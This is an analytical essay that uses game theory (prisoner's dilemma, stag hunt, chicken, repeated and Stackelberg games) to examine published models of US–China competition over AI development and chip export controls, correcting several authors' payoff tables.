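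Authors usually identify a game by the order of four payoffs. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the conventional letters: *R* (reward) if both cooperate, *T* (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, *S* (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector, and *P* (punishment) if both defect. In its example of a nuclear arms race, a country that builds weapons loses 1, and if it builds alone, it also takes 2 from its rival. So *T* = 1, *R* = 0, *P* = −1 and *S* = −2, which satisfies the order a prisoner's dilemma requires, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

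If restricting counts as defecting, *T* > *R* means that *d* is positive, *P* > *S* means that *d* + *e* is positive, and *R* > *P* means that *h* is greater than *d* + *e*.

### Löchel and Tang's economic tables

Löchel and Tang (2024) give three payoff tables in *Great Power Rivalry in the 21st Century*, two for different dates in the 2018 tariff war and one for competition over technology. The tables list the American payoff first.

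| Outcome | July 6, 2018 | September 24, 2018 | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 10 |
| Only the US defects | 6, −6.8 | 6, −6.8 | 6, −10 |
| Only China defects | −6.8, 6 | −6.8, 6 | −10, 6 |
| Both defect | −3.4, −3.4 | −6, −20 | −3, −3 |
| Equilibrium | Both defect | Only the US defects | Both defect |

"Defect" here is broader than "restrict". It covers decoupling in general, including barriers to non-technology trade, and the two 2018 tables are about tariffs. Even in the technology case, Löchel and Tang list different kinds of Chinese retaliation. Export controls on rare earths, gallium and germanium deny the United States inputs, but barring operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron does not. The Micron restriction resembles Beijing's later limits on H200 imports.

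The July table is a prisoner's dilemma for both countries, since 6 > 5 > −3.4 > −6.8. The September table changes only the cell where both countries defect. If the United States defects, China gets −20 by retaliating and −6.8 by staying open, so it stays open. The United States still prefers to defect whatever China does. The equilibrium therefore moves from mutual restriction to restriction by the United States alone, with payoffs of 6 for the United States and −6.8 for China.

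The equilibrium moves because of the change in the Chinese payoff. Any value below −6.8 would have moved it, so −7 would have had the same effect as −20. The change in the American payoff from −3.4 to −6 has no effect on the equilibrium, but if that payoff had also fallen below −6.8, the game would have become chicken.

Löchel and Tang attribute the new numbers to the trade imbalance, since the United States bought more from China than China bought from the United States. But American tariffs hurt Chinese exporters whether or not China retaliates, so that harm belongs in both cells where the United States defects. The September table puts it in only one. If China's payoff from staying open fell by the same 16.6 points, to −23.4, China would still retaliate. The September payoffs hold only if retaliating had itself become very harmful to China, which the trade imbalance doesn't establish.

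The September table also matches events only loosely. Löchel and Tang connect it to the truce of December 2018, which followed a Chinese promise to buy more American goods. A one-sided Chinese concession fits the equilibrium reasonably well, but the tariff war then resumed, which the table can't explain unless the payoffs changed again.

In the technology table, the United States' payoffs fit a prisoner's dilemma (6 > 5 > −3 > −10). China's do not, because it gets 10 from mutual cooperation and only 6 from restricting while the United States stays open. The United States would restrict whatever China did, and China would match the United States, so mutual restriction is still the only equilibrium. But Löchel and Tang call the game a prisoner's dilemma, and it fails their own condition for one, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. They also quote a rule from Yin and Hamilton (2018), whose model they adapt,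 that changes to payoffs must preserve the original order of preference. Neither the September table nor the technology table preserves China's original order.

Löchel and Tang get the figure of 10 by assuming that China values cooperation twice as much as the United States does. One of their reasons is that American controls damage Chinese growth, but this again puts the harm in the wrong place. Raising China's payoff from mutual cooperation by 5 has the same effect as lowering its other three payoffs by 5, including the one where only China restricts and there are no American controls to do damage. If the harm is counted only where the United States restricts, China's payoffs are 5 when both cooperate, 6 when only China restricts, −15 when only the United States restricts and −8 when both restrict, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. There could be other good reasons to think that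 China would rather not restrict an open United States, such as the export customers it would lose.

The distinction matters for policy even though the equilibrium is the same. If the table is right as printed, American restraint would be enough to keep China open, so a public American commitment to restraint could change the outcome, but if China's payoffs also form a prisoner's dilemma, China would take advantage of that restraint.

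Löchel and Tang attribute both countries' preference for answering a restriction (−3 rather than −10) to domestic politics. They argue that the Communist Party has tied its prestige to technological leadership, and that American politicians of both parties gain from presenting China as a threat. These motives could plausibly explain the positive *e* that a matching power needs, but they do little to justify the size of the numbers, which Löchel and Tang call "arbitrary" when they introduce the basic model.

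The payoff sizes look inconsistent across tables. Mutual defection in the economic game leads to a second, military game, in which both countries get −10 if neither backs down. Löchel and Tang describe a full-scale military confrontation as the worst case. Yet China gets −20 from the tariff war of September 2018, and either country gets −10 from leaving a technology restriction unanswered. Since one game leads to the other, the payoffs should share a scale, but they evidently do not. This doesn't affect the equilibria within each table, which depend only on the order of the payoffs, but it would undermine any calculation that weighed the chance of war against the gains from a chip ban.

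### Root's sabotage model

Root's simplest model, the game of mutual sabotage, meets the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. His later models add, in turn, "wonder weapons" (destabilizing weapons that might come from a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence, or AGI), repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. He finds that each addition worsens competition and instability.

In the simplest game, both powers already choose sabotage, so wonder weapons don't change that choice, but they can make sabotage harder to stop. For example, if fear of the rival's weapons raised the gain from sabotage from 2 to 5, an agreement would hold only if its rewards or penalties were worth more than 5. A preemptive strike changes the game more because it adds a third move. With three moves each, there are nine outcomes, and *d*, *h* and *e* no longer describe a power's payoffs.

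Root's last extension works in the other direction by adding the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. He concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. A shared risk can restrain a power only if that power's own move increases the risk. A danger that will arrive whichever move the power makes lowers the payoff from both moves equally, so it does not affect the choice.

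How much of this applies to export controls depends on what counts as sabotage. Refusing a chip license is an administrative act, whereas disabling a data center is an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI program are not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry them out without nuclear weapons. The essay criticizes a proposal to deter AI races through mutual threats of sabotage, not Root's model. But a payoff table should include only moves the players can make, so if the essay is right, Root's result is easier to defend for economic restrictions than for physical attacks.

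### The RAND model of development speed

Abraham and colleagues model how fast each country develops AGI rather than whether it sells chips to the other. *A* and *B* are again the payoffs from finishing first and second, *x* is the slower country's chance of finishing first, and *c* is the shared cost of acceleration.

Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating changes a country's average payoff from 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* to (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. The difference is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*, so accelerating raises the payoff only if the gain from better odds exceeds *c*. Against an accelerating rival, the country loses *c* whether or not it accelerates, so accelerating affects its payoff only by improving its odds.

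For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the better odds are worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| One country's payoff | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country accelerates | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when *c* rises from 1 to 2, passing the published threshold of 1.6. At *c* = 2 it is still less stable than mutual acceleration, although Abraham and colleagues describe it as "as stable as mutual acceleration" once the threshold is passed. A country loses only 0.4 by leaving mutual restraint but 1.6 by leaving mutual acceleration, so it should hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival will. Restraint becomes the risk-dominant choice only when *c* exceeds 3.2.

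The result also depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If the shared cost is instead 1 when one country accelerates and 3 when both do, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 3 by accelerating and 3.4 by holding back, so it holds back. It still gains by accelerating if its rival holds back, so the game becomes chicken. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change, along with equal payoffs, shared perceptions of the risk and simultaneous moves.

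The model can be adapted to export controls, though the published version does not do this. In the adaptation, each power improves its odds by cutting off the other's chips, by the same amount as it did by accelerating. A trade loss *t*, which each restriction inflicts on both powers, replaces the shared danger. Compared with mutual openness, a power gets 1.6 − *t* if it alone restricts, −1.6 − *t* if only its rival does, and −2*t* if both do, since the odds are then even again. This is a prisoner's dilemma if *t* is below 1.6, while above 1.6 neither power restricts, whatever the other does. No value of *t* produces a stag hunt, so the more hopeful half of the RAND result doesn't carry over to chip controls.

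### Why a larger disaster may not deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large shared danger fails to restrain countries once a race is under way. In his model, the first country to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth *V* in total, of which the follower receives a share *S* (a different *S* from the sucker's payoff) and the leader the rest. Otherwise both countries lose *D*. The average payoffs are

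- for the leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where countries deploy at an expected loss to avoid coming second.

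With illustrative values of *I* = 1, π = 0.8 and *S* = 0, leading beats following once *V* exceeds 1.25. If *D* = 20, deployment is worth its risks only when *V* exceeds 6.25, and if *D* = 40, only when *V* exceeds 11.25. A worse disaster leaves the first threshold alone and widens the region. (Tan's proof subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order and then drops a minus sign, but this conclusion is correct.)

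Tan contrasts this result with the RAND model, but *c* also cancels out of that model once the rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival that may hold back, while Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. He compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys. If waiting would keep the AGI off the market, a country should compare deployment with the status quo, and *D* would count in full. Tan and Abraham and colleagues therefore disagree mainly about whether a rival might still hold back, and knowing the size of the disaster would not settle that question.

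Tan's conclusion also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the follower received 40 percent of the benefit, leading would beat following only if *S* exceeded 6.25, rather than 1.25. A lead may not be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. It adds that fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis even if the fear were unfounded. Predictions of behavior should therefore use the value of *S* that governments believe in.

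### The moratorium model

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful about a mutual pause on superintelligence. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and express the harm from losing control, *C*, relative to that value. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ is technological uncertainty. The higher σ is, the less the outcome depends on who is ahead or faster. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none.

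The paper's formulas give the thresholds below for two equally capable states. The first three rows use settings the paper maps, and the last two change the risk as a test.

| *W* | σ | Risk from racing | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15% | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15% | *C* above 0.76 | *C* above 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15% | *C* above 0.81 | *C* above 5.91 |
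| 1 | 0.1 | 1% | *C* above 3.76 | *C* above 4.21 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 30% | *C* above 0.58 | *C* above 21.27 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above 8.86 times, each pauses even if the other races. Between these values, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. More uncertainty or a smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, as Roussel and colleagues report.

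In the last column, the potential disaster needed to make a state pause alone gets larger, oddly, as racing becomes more dangerous. This happens because the model uses one number for both the risk of racing and the speed gained from it, so a state that accepts a 30 percent risk also gets twice the boost of one that accepts 15 percent. The model cannot represent a government that thinks racing is much faster and only slightly dangerous, which may well describe the governments that matter. The 15 percent is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The researchers were not asked how much of that risk comes from racing.

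When both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with perfect safety, so a mutual "pause" is closer to a slow, careful race than to a moratorium. Suppose instead that a pause meant nobody built it, and that each state valued this outcome at 0.5, the average payoff from a mutual pause in the first row. A state that broke the ban would then be the only one building and would be certain to finish first. To deter it, *C* would have to exceed 2.33 instead of 1.59.

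Tan's cancellation is the most serious challenge to the idea that a state might pause alone. The cancellation is not quite complete here, because a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18 percent of the time, and those wins are safe. Pausing therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to about 12.3 percent, so *C* has to reach 8.86 before the state would pause. If a pausing state could never win, *C* would cancel completely and no disaster would be bad enough to make it pause.

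Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, new AI safety institutes and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. Tan points out that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while the warnings multiplied. Neither observation settles whether the cost matters, because a cost that is rising but still below the threshold produces the same behavior as one that doesn't affect the choice at all. The poll also covered only Americans, and a mutual pause requires Beijing to be worried too.

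### Babic and Wong's stag hunt

Babic and Wong give no payoff table and base their stag hunt on the kind of resource that countries compete for. In their account, a race is over something rivalrous, meaning the two sides cannot both enjoy it, and non-excludable, meaning neither can keep it from the other. AI models are excludable, because a company can shut out foreign users, and non-rivalrous, because one country's use of a model does not prevent another's. They say that some economists call a situation with such resources a stag hunt.

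However, the type of good does not determine the order of the payoffs. Two countries can share a technology at almost no cost and still each prefer to be the only one that has it. Excludability makes a restriction possible and non-rivalry makes it wasteful, but both are compatible with a prisoner's dilemma. The classification also fits chips badly, since a processor installed in Shanghai is not available in Texas.

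Their example of a race is the cliff-edge contest in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, which is a game of chicken. Showing that AI competition is unlike chicken does not rule out modeling it as a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock.

For a stag hunt, *d* also has to be negative for both countries. The article itself quotes a reason to doubt that it is negative for the United States. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, credits export controls with significantly slowing the growth of China's chipmaking capability. The historian Hal Brands goes further in a 2026 volume on AI and geopolitics, writing that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage" (quoted in Alnajar's review of the book).

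A government that agreed with Brands and thought chip controls preserved the advantage would prefer restricting alone to mutual openness. The result would then resemble Löchel and Tang's technology table, with both sides restricting, even if China were willing to match American restraint. Babic and Wong's strongest reply is that the controls preserve less of an advantage than their supporters think, and the adaptation by Chinese developers lends this some support. But that is a claim about the size and sign of *d*, so it would need evidence of what the controls achieve, which the classification of goods cannot provide.

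## Adding repetition, retaliation and truces

A single-round payoff table leaves out how each country would respond to the other's move. In practice, both governments revise their controls every few months and expect to do so again. When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, it planned a replacement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. If the rival retaliates, a restriction that benefits a country in one round may leave it no better off over several.

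The one-shot table is still the better guide to moves with lasting effects. If Chinese companies redesign their products around domestic chips, lifting an American ban a year later won't bring all the sales back.

### How the threat of retaliation can keep both sides open

Suppose the two powers play the prisoner's dilemma with *d* = 2, *h* = 5 and *e* = 0 again and again, with no known end. In each period, a power gets 0 if both stay open, 2 if it alone restricts, −5 if only its rival does, and −3 if both restrict. (The numerical examples in this section are illustrative unless the text names a source.)

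The discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now, on a scale from 0 to 1. A government has a low δ if it is impatient or doubts there will be a next period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, so one number can cover both. A government that values next year at 90 percent of this year, and sees an 80 percent chance that the rivalry will continue in its present form, has a δ of 0.72.

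Now suppose both powers follow a grim trigger: stay open as long as both always have, but restrict forever once either has restricted. If neither breaks the pattern, each gets 0 in every period. A power that breaks it gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later period. Discounted, those losses add up to 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ and so on, which equals 3δ/(1 − δ). Breaking the pattern doesn't pay if

2 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.4.

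The threat is credible because restricting is the best reply to a rival that will restrict forever.

For any prisoner's dilemma in the template, the threshold discount factor is *d*/(*h* − *e*). The harm *h* had no effect on either power's choice in the one-shot game, but in the repeated game the threat of it deters each power from restricting. Raising *h* from 5 to 10 would lower the threshold to 0.2. In deadlock, where *h* = 1 and both powers prefer mutual restriction, the formula gives 2, which no discount factor can reach, so repetition can't sustain a truce.

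A threshold of 0.4 is not very demanding. Each period lasts as long as a rival needs to respond, which for export controls may be weeks or months, and few governments value next year less than half as much as this one. But an official who expects to leave office soon may care much less about retaliation that will fall on a successor.

Repetition makes competition worse in Root's model. Repeating an unchanged prisoner's dilemma cannot have this effect, because each power can always guarantee itself at least −3 per period by restricting. His result probably depends on the "wonder weapons" he had already added, or on a lead that accumulates from round to round.

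### Tit-for-tat and truces

A power that plays tit-for-tat starts open and then copies its rival's previous move. Against a tit-for-tat rival, a power that restricts once and then reopens gains 2 now and loses 5 in the next period, so the threshold is again 0.4.

After a breach, two powers that both play tit-for-tat would take turns restricting each other forever. The power that is supposed to retaliate can expect payoffs of 2, then −5, then 2 again, and so on. If its δ is above 0.4, this sequence is worth less than the 0 it would get by letting the breach go. A rival that foresees this has less reason to fear retaliation.

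The grim trigger is too harsh. Permanent restriction lowers both powers' payoffs by 3 per period, so both would soon want to negotiate an end to it, and a power that expects those negotiations may not believe the threat to restrict forever.

A truce after a limited punishment partly avoids both problems. Suppose that after a breach both powers restrict for a fixed number of periods and then reopen. One period of mutual restriction deters a breach if δ is at least 0.67. Two periods lower the threshold to 0.46, close to the 0.4 needed when punishment is permanent. A government can therefore agree to truces without losing much deterrence, provided the punishment lasts long enough to cancel the gain from the breach.

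### Hidden measures and smuggling

So far each power has noticed a breach right away. If a breach goes unnoticed for two periods, the power that commits it collects 2 twice before retaliation begins. It then stays open only if

2 + 2δ ≤ 3δ²/(1 − δ), which means δ² ≥ 0.4, or δ of at least about 0.63.

With four unnoticed periods, the threshold is about 0.80.

A published chip ban is visible at once, but slow license approvals, extra customs checks and informal instructions to companies are harder for the other side to distinguish from ordinary bureaucracy. A truce that covers only published rules therefore gives both governments a reason to switch to these less visible measures.

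Smuggling usually undermines a restriction rather than an agreement to stay open. If smuggled chips cut the harm that American controls do to China from 5 to 3, the threat of those controls deters China only if its δ is at least 0.67. But smuggling also reduces Washington's gain from restricting, which makes it easier for Washington to stay open. Smuggling becomes a hidden breach only if an agreement caps the flow of chips and a government lets smugglers exceed the cap.

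The simple table probably understates the damage from slow detection, because a technological lead can outlast the cheating that produced it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance AI while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If AI capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster. At intermediate levels of risk, the threat of an all-out race keeps both at a safe pace only if each learns of the other's progress within a certain time. With a longer delay, a cheater can build a lead that retaliation won't remove. Even a very short delay is too long when the risk is low, but the delay doesn't matter when the risk is high enough, because fear of disaster alone holds each firm back.

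Detection does not have to be certain to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered and 1.0 from an open race. With these values, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating.

In Gan's model, however, the time available to respond shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret program by the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 months two years later. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after 18.9 months it would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, but an agreement on export controls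 could weaken in a similar way if each side stockpiled chips or minerals while trade was open, because retaliation would then take longer to hurt.

### A known last round, or a sudden one

Cooperation can unravel if both powers know when the game will end. Suppose period 10 is the last. Nobody can retaliate afterward, so both restrict in period 10. Since nothing done in period 9 can change that, both also restrict in period 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extension by Becker and Cudd in which the players don't need to know the exact end date, only that from some date on, the game will be too unlikely to continue for retaliation to deter anyone.

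People rarely follow this logic. According to the encyclopedia, they behave in long games of known length much as they do in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. Kreps and colleagues suggested in 1982 that one explanation is that even a small suspicion that the other player follows tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation until close to the end. A truce with an expiry date can therefore hold, particularly if both sides expect to extend it.

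A decisive AI breakthrough could end the game. If it came at random, and neither power's restrictions affected who achieved it, this risk would simply lower δ. A government's δ that would otherwise be 0.95 would fall below the 0.4 threshold only if the chance of a breakthrough exceeded about 58 percent per period. If breaches went unnoticed for two periods, that limit would be about 33 percent.

But a chip ban may well affect who achieves the breakthrough, and the winner might no longer fear retaliation. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that states usually hold each other accountable through repeated dealings, whereas a state with a decisive AI advantage might "outgrow the international system entirely". They think it is unclear whether such an advantage is technically possible. A government could still act on the fear of one. If both governments came to believe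 that a breakthrough was very close, they would be in nearly the same position as players who know which round is the last.

### The RAND model over time

Abraham and colleagues include such a breakthrough in a repeated version of their AGI race model. In each round, both countries choose their pace. With probability *p*, nobody develops AGI, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress and play again. Otherwise AGI arrives, the game ends and they receive the payoffs of the one-shot model.

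Each country's interim return is *C* if both keep to the baseline and *D* if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, that country gets *F* and the other gets *E*. The table uses the values from the earlier one-shot example (*A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 1) and adds *p* = 0.8, *C* = 1, *D* = 0, *E* = −0.5 and *F* = 1.5.

| One country's payoff | When AGI arrives | Interim return per round | Long-run value |
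|---|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Only this country accelerates | 6.6 | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3.4 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The long-run value is the AGI payoff plus *p*/(1 − *p*) times the interim return. With *p* = 0.8, that means four interim returns on average.

In the version without memory, each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

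[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

Here the left side is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and the right side is −0.5, so restraint fails. A country gets 12.6 by accelerating against a cautious rival and 10 by holding back.

If the countries remember past moves, they can use a grim trigger. A country that accelerates has a 20 percent chance of reaching the AGI payoffs in that round and getting 6.6. Otherwise it gets 1.5 and enters a permanent race worth 5. Its expected payoff is 0.2 × 6.6 + 0.8 × (1.5 + 5) = 6.52. Restraint is worth 10, so both countries keep restraining themselves. In this example, they would do so until the chance of AGI in each round reached about 64 percent.

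When AGI is unlikely in any given round, restraint in a game without memory requires the interim return *C* to be greater than *F*, the interim return from accelerating alone. If the game has memory, *C* only has to be greater than *D*, the interim return when both accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues list a high *p* among the conditions that favor cooperation. In the version without memory, a high *p* favors cooperation only if *C* is greater than *F*. With the numbers above, no value of *p* makes restraint an equilibrium. If *c* were 2 instead of 1, restraint would be an equilibrium only when *p* was below about 0.44, because the shared danger would have to be near enough to outweigh the interim gains from accelerating.

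For export controls, the interim returns would include this year's chip sales and mineral supplies. A power that bans exports loses sales immediately, so *F* may well be below *C*. If *F* is 0.5 and there is no shared danger (*c* = 0), the left side of the condition is 0.4 and the right side is 0.5, so openness holds even without memory. Openness would fail if the chance of a breakthrough per round rose from 20 percent to above about 24 percent.

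The model also treats the two countries as equals in every round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives reason to doubt predictions based on that assumption. In the experiment, players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, with an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round from the fifth on. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and avoided the cost of safety. The paper reports that falling behind drove players toward unsafe choices, so a lagging power may be harder to deter than the symmetric model suggests.

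### Many equilibria

The main objection to repeated-game models is that they allow too many equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma above, permanent openness is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.4, but permanent restriction is always an equilibrium too. If both countries are patient enough, they could even sustain an equilibrium in which China always stays open and the United States restricts every other period. China would average −2.5, which is still better than the −3 from permanent mutual restriction. Under the folk theorem, almost any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

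The theory does not determine which of these patterns will occur. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote Fudenberg and Maskin's complaint that "the theory does not make sharp predictions." *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, likewise concludes that neither infinite repetition nor an uncertain end date satisfactorily escapes the unraveling argument. Gan's model has the same limitation, since mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring could support a pause.

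One reply is that the theory at least identifies when cooperation should fail. In laboratory games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that it declined to low levels as players gained experience. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a later survey of such experiments, found cooperation more likely where it could be an equilibrium. These results suggest that the threshold for δ is worth calculating, although laboratory players are not governments.

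The payoffs also determine how much trust openness requires. If each power chooses between the grim trigger and restricting forever, the grim trigger is the better choice when the probability that the rival has also chosen it is at least 2(1 − δ)/(3δ).

| Discount factor | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% |
| 0.57 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 7% |

Openness is therefore risk-dominant only when δ is above about 0.57. More harmful restrictions also lower the confidence needed for openness, which they did not do in the one-shot stag hunt. With δ = 0.5, raising *h* from 5 to 10 lowers the required confidence from 67 percent to 25 percent.

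*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can permanently stop developing a dangerous technology but suspect that their rival may be a type that never stops. Every equilibrium is a race to disaster when trust is low, while stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria when trust is moderate. Better monitoring can make matters worse when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

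## Letting one power commit first

In a repeated game, permanent openness and permanent restriction can both be equilibria. A Stackelberg game usually has one solution, because one power fixes its move and the other only has to reply. To solve a game with two moves each, a modeler

1. names the leader,
2. finds the follower's best reply to each of the leader's moves, and
3. compares the leader's payoffs in the two outcomes that result.

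The follower's reply pattern decides which two outcomes the leader compares. In the table, *d*, *h* and *e* are the leader's. (Numerical examples in this section are illustrative unless the text names a source.)

| Follower's reply pattern | Leader's payoff from staying open | Leader's payoff from restricting | Leader restricts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always restrict | −*h* | *d* − *h* + *e* | *d* + *e* is positive |
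| Never restrict | 0 | *d* | *d* is positive |
| Match | 0 | *d* − *h* + *e* | *d* + *e* is greater than *h* |
| Do the opposite | −*h* | *d* | *d* + *h* is positive |

The main result is that the order of moves can matter only if the follower matches the leader's choice or does the opposite. This follows from the first two rows, where the conditions are the same as in the simultaneous game. If the follower restricts whatever the leader does, the leader can't influence that choice, so it picks its best reply to a restriction. In the simultaneous game it would predict the same restriction and pick the same reply. The argument also works for a follower that never restricts.

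In the prisoner's dilemma with *d* = 2, *h* = 5 and *e* = 0, each power does better by restricting, whatever the other does. A leader therefore gets −5 by staying open and −3 by restricting, so both powers restrict regardless of who moves first. If the United States made a binding commitment to stay open, China would still restrict, which would give China 2 and the United States −5.

The harm *h*, which had no effect on best replies in the simultaneous game, matters in the last two rows. A leader whose rival matches its move is restricted only if it restricts first, so it stays open if *h* is large enough. A leader whose rival does the opposite may restrict even at a loss. With *d* = −1 and *h* = 5, it gets −1 by restricting and −5 by staying open, because the rival would then restrict it.

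### The technology table with a leader

Under the payoffs that Löchel and Tang give for competition over technology, the United States always restricts and China matches, which is the pattern in which the order of moves matters most.

| Who moves first | Leader's payoff from staying open | Leader's payoff from restricting | Outcome (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | | | −3, −3 |
| United States | 5 | −3 | 5, 10 |
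| China | −10 | −3 | −3, −3 |

If Washington moves first, Beijing copies its move, so Washington is choosing between mutual openness and mutual restriction, and it chooses openness. If Beijing moves first, Washington restricts whatever Beijing does, so Beijing restricts too, to avoid the −10 it would get by staying open.

In the technology game, Löchel and Tang take the American decision to restrict as given and work out only China's reply. They keep the full sequential analysis for military conflict, even though in the history they describe, Washington cut off chips and Beijing then restricted gallium and germanium. Under their payoffs, both countries would have stayed open if Washington could have committed first and knew that China would match its choice. Since both imposed restrictions, either one of those conditions failed or the payoffs are wrong. The correction suggested earlier counts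 the harm from American controls only in outcomes where the United States imposes them. With that change, China restricts whatever Washington does, and the outcome is −3 for the United States and −8 for China regardless of the order of moves.

The open outcome also depends on the United States keeping its word. Once China has stayed open, the United States could restrict and get 6 instead of 5, which would leave China with −10. If China sees that the United States can reverse its move, it will restrict to protect itself. A power that can still change its move after the other has replied is in effect the follower, even if it announced its policy first.

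Washington's temptation to restrict is small here, so a small penalty would remove it. In Schelling's (1980) account, a player commits by attaching a penalty to its own alternatives, and the commitment holds only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose restricting reduced Washington's payoff by an extra *k*, perhaps through lost reputation. If *k* were above 1, Washington would stay open as long as China did, and both powers would choose openness whichever moved first. If *k* were also below 7, Washington would still answer a Chinese restriction with one of its own.

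In a stag hunt, the leader only has to choose openness first and be seen to do so, because restricting after the follower has matched its openness would lower the leader's payoff by 1.

Washington might gain a little more by committing to restrict with a set probability. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can make this kind of commitment never does worse than in the simultaneous game. In the technology table, China stays open as long as it thinks the chance of an American restriction is no more than 4 in 11. Washington could therefore restrict about 36 percent of the time and average a payoff of 5.36. A government is unlikely to set export policy at random, but restricting a fixed part of the trade would have a similar effect if the payoffs scaled in proportion.

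### Chicken, and the danger of two leaders

In chicken, with *d* = 2, *h* = 5 and *e* = −4, the follower does the opposite of the leader. If the leader restricts, the follower loses 5 by accepting the restriction and 7 by retaliating, so it accepts. The leader therefore restricts and gets 2, which is why both powers would like to lead.

Löchel and Tang find the same in their military game, where the first state to make a credible threat gains 1, the other loses 1, and each loses 10 if neither backs down. They list a second equilibrium, in which the leader backs down because the follower plans to stand firm regardless. Backward induction rules it out, because a follower that had already seen the leader stand firm would rather lose 1 than 10.

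All this assumes that the leader has judged its rival correctly. In one of Löchel and Tang's scenarios, the United States recognizes Taiwan's independence, and yielding becomes at least as costly for China as war. China then stands firm, and moving first gains the United States nothing. A leader could make a similar mistake with technology restrictions. Suppose it thinks that the follower will yield to restrictions with probability *p* and will otherwise restrict no matter what the leader does. Restricting gives the leader 2*p* − 7(1 − *p*) on average, and staying open gives it −5, because either kind of follower would restrict an open leader. Restricting is better if *p* is above 2/9, or about 22 percent, so a leader could reasonably restrict even if it thought retaliation much more likely than not.

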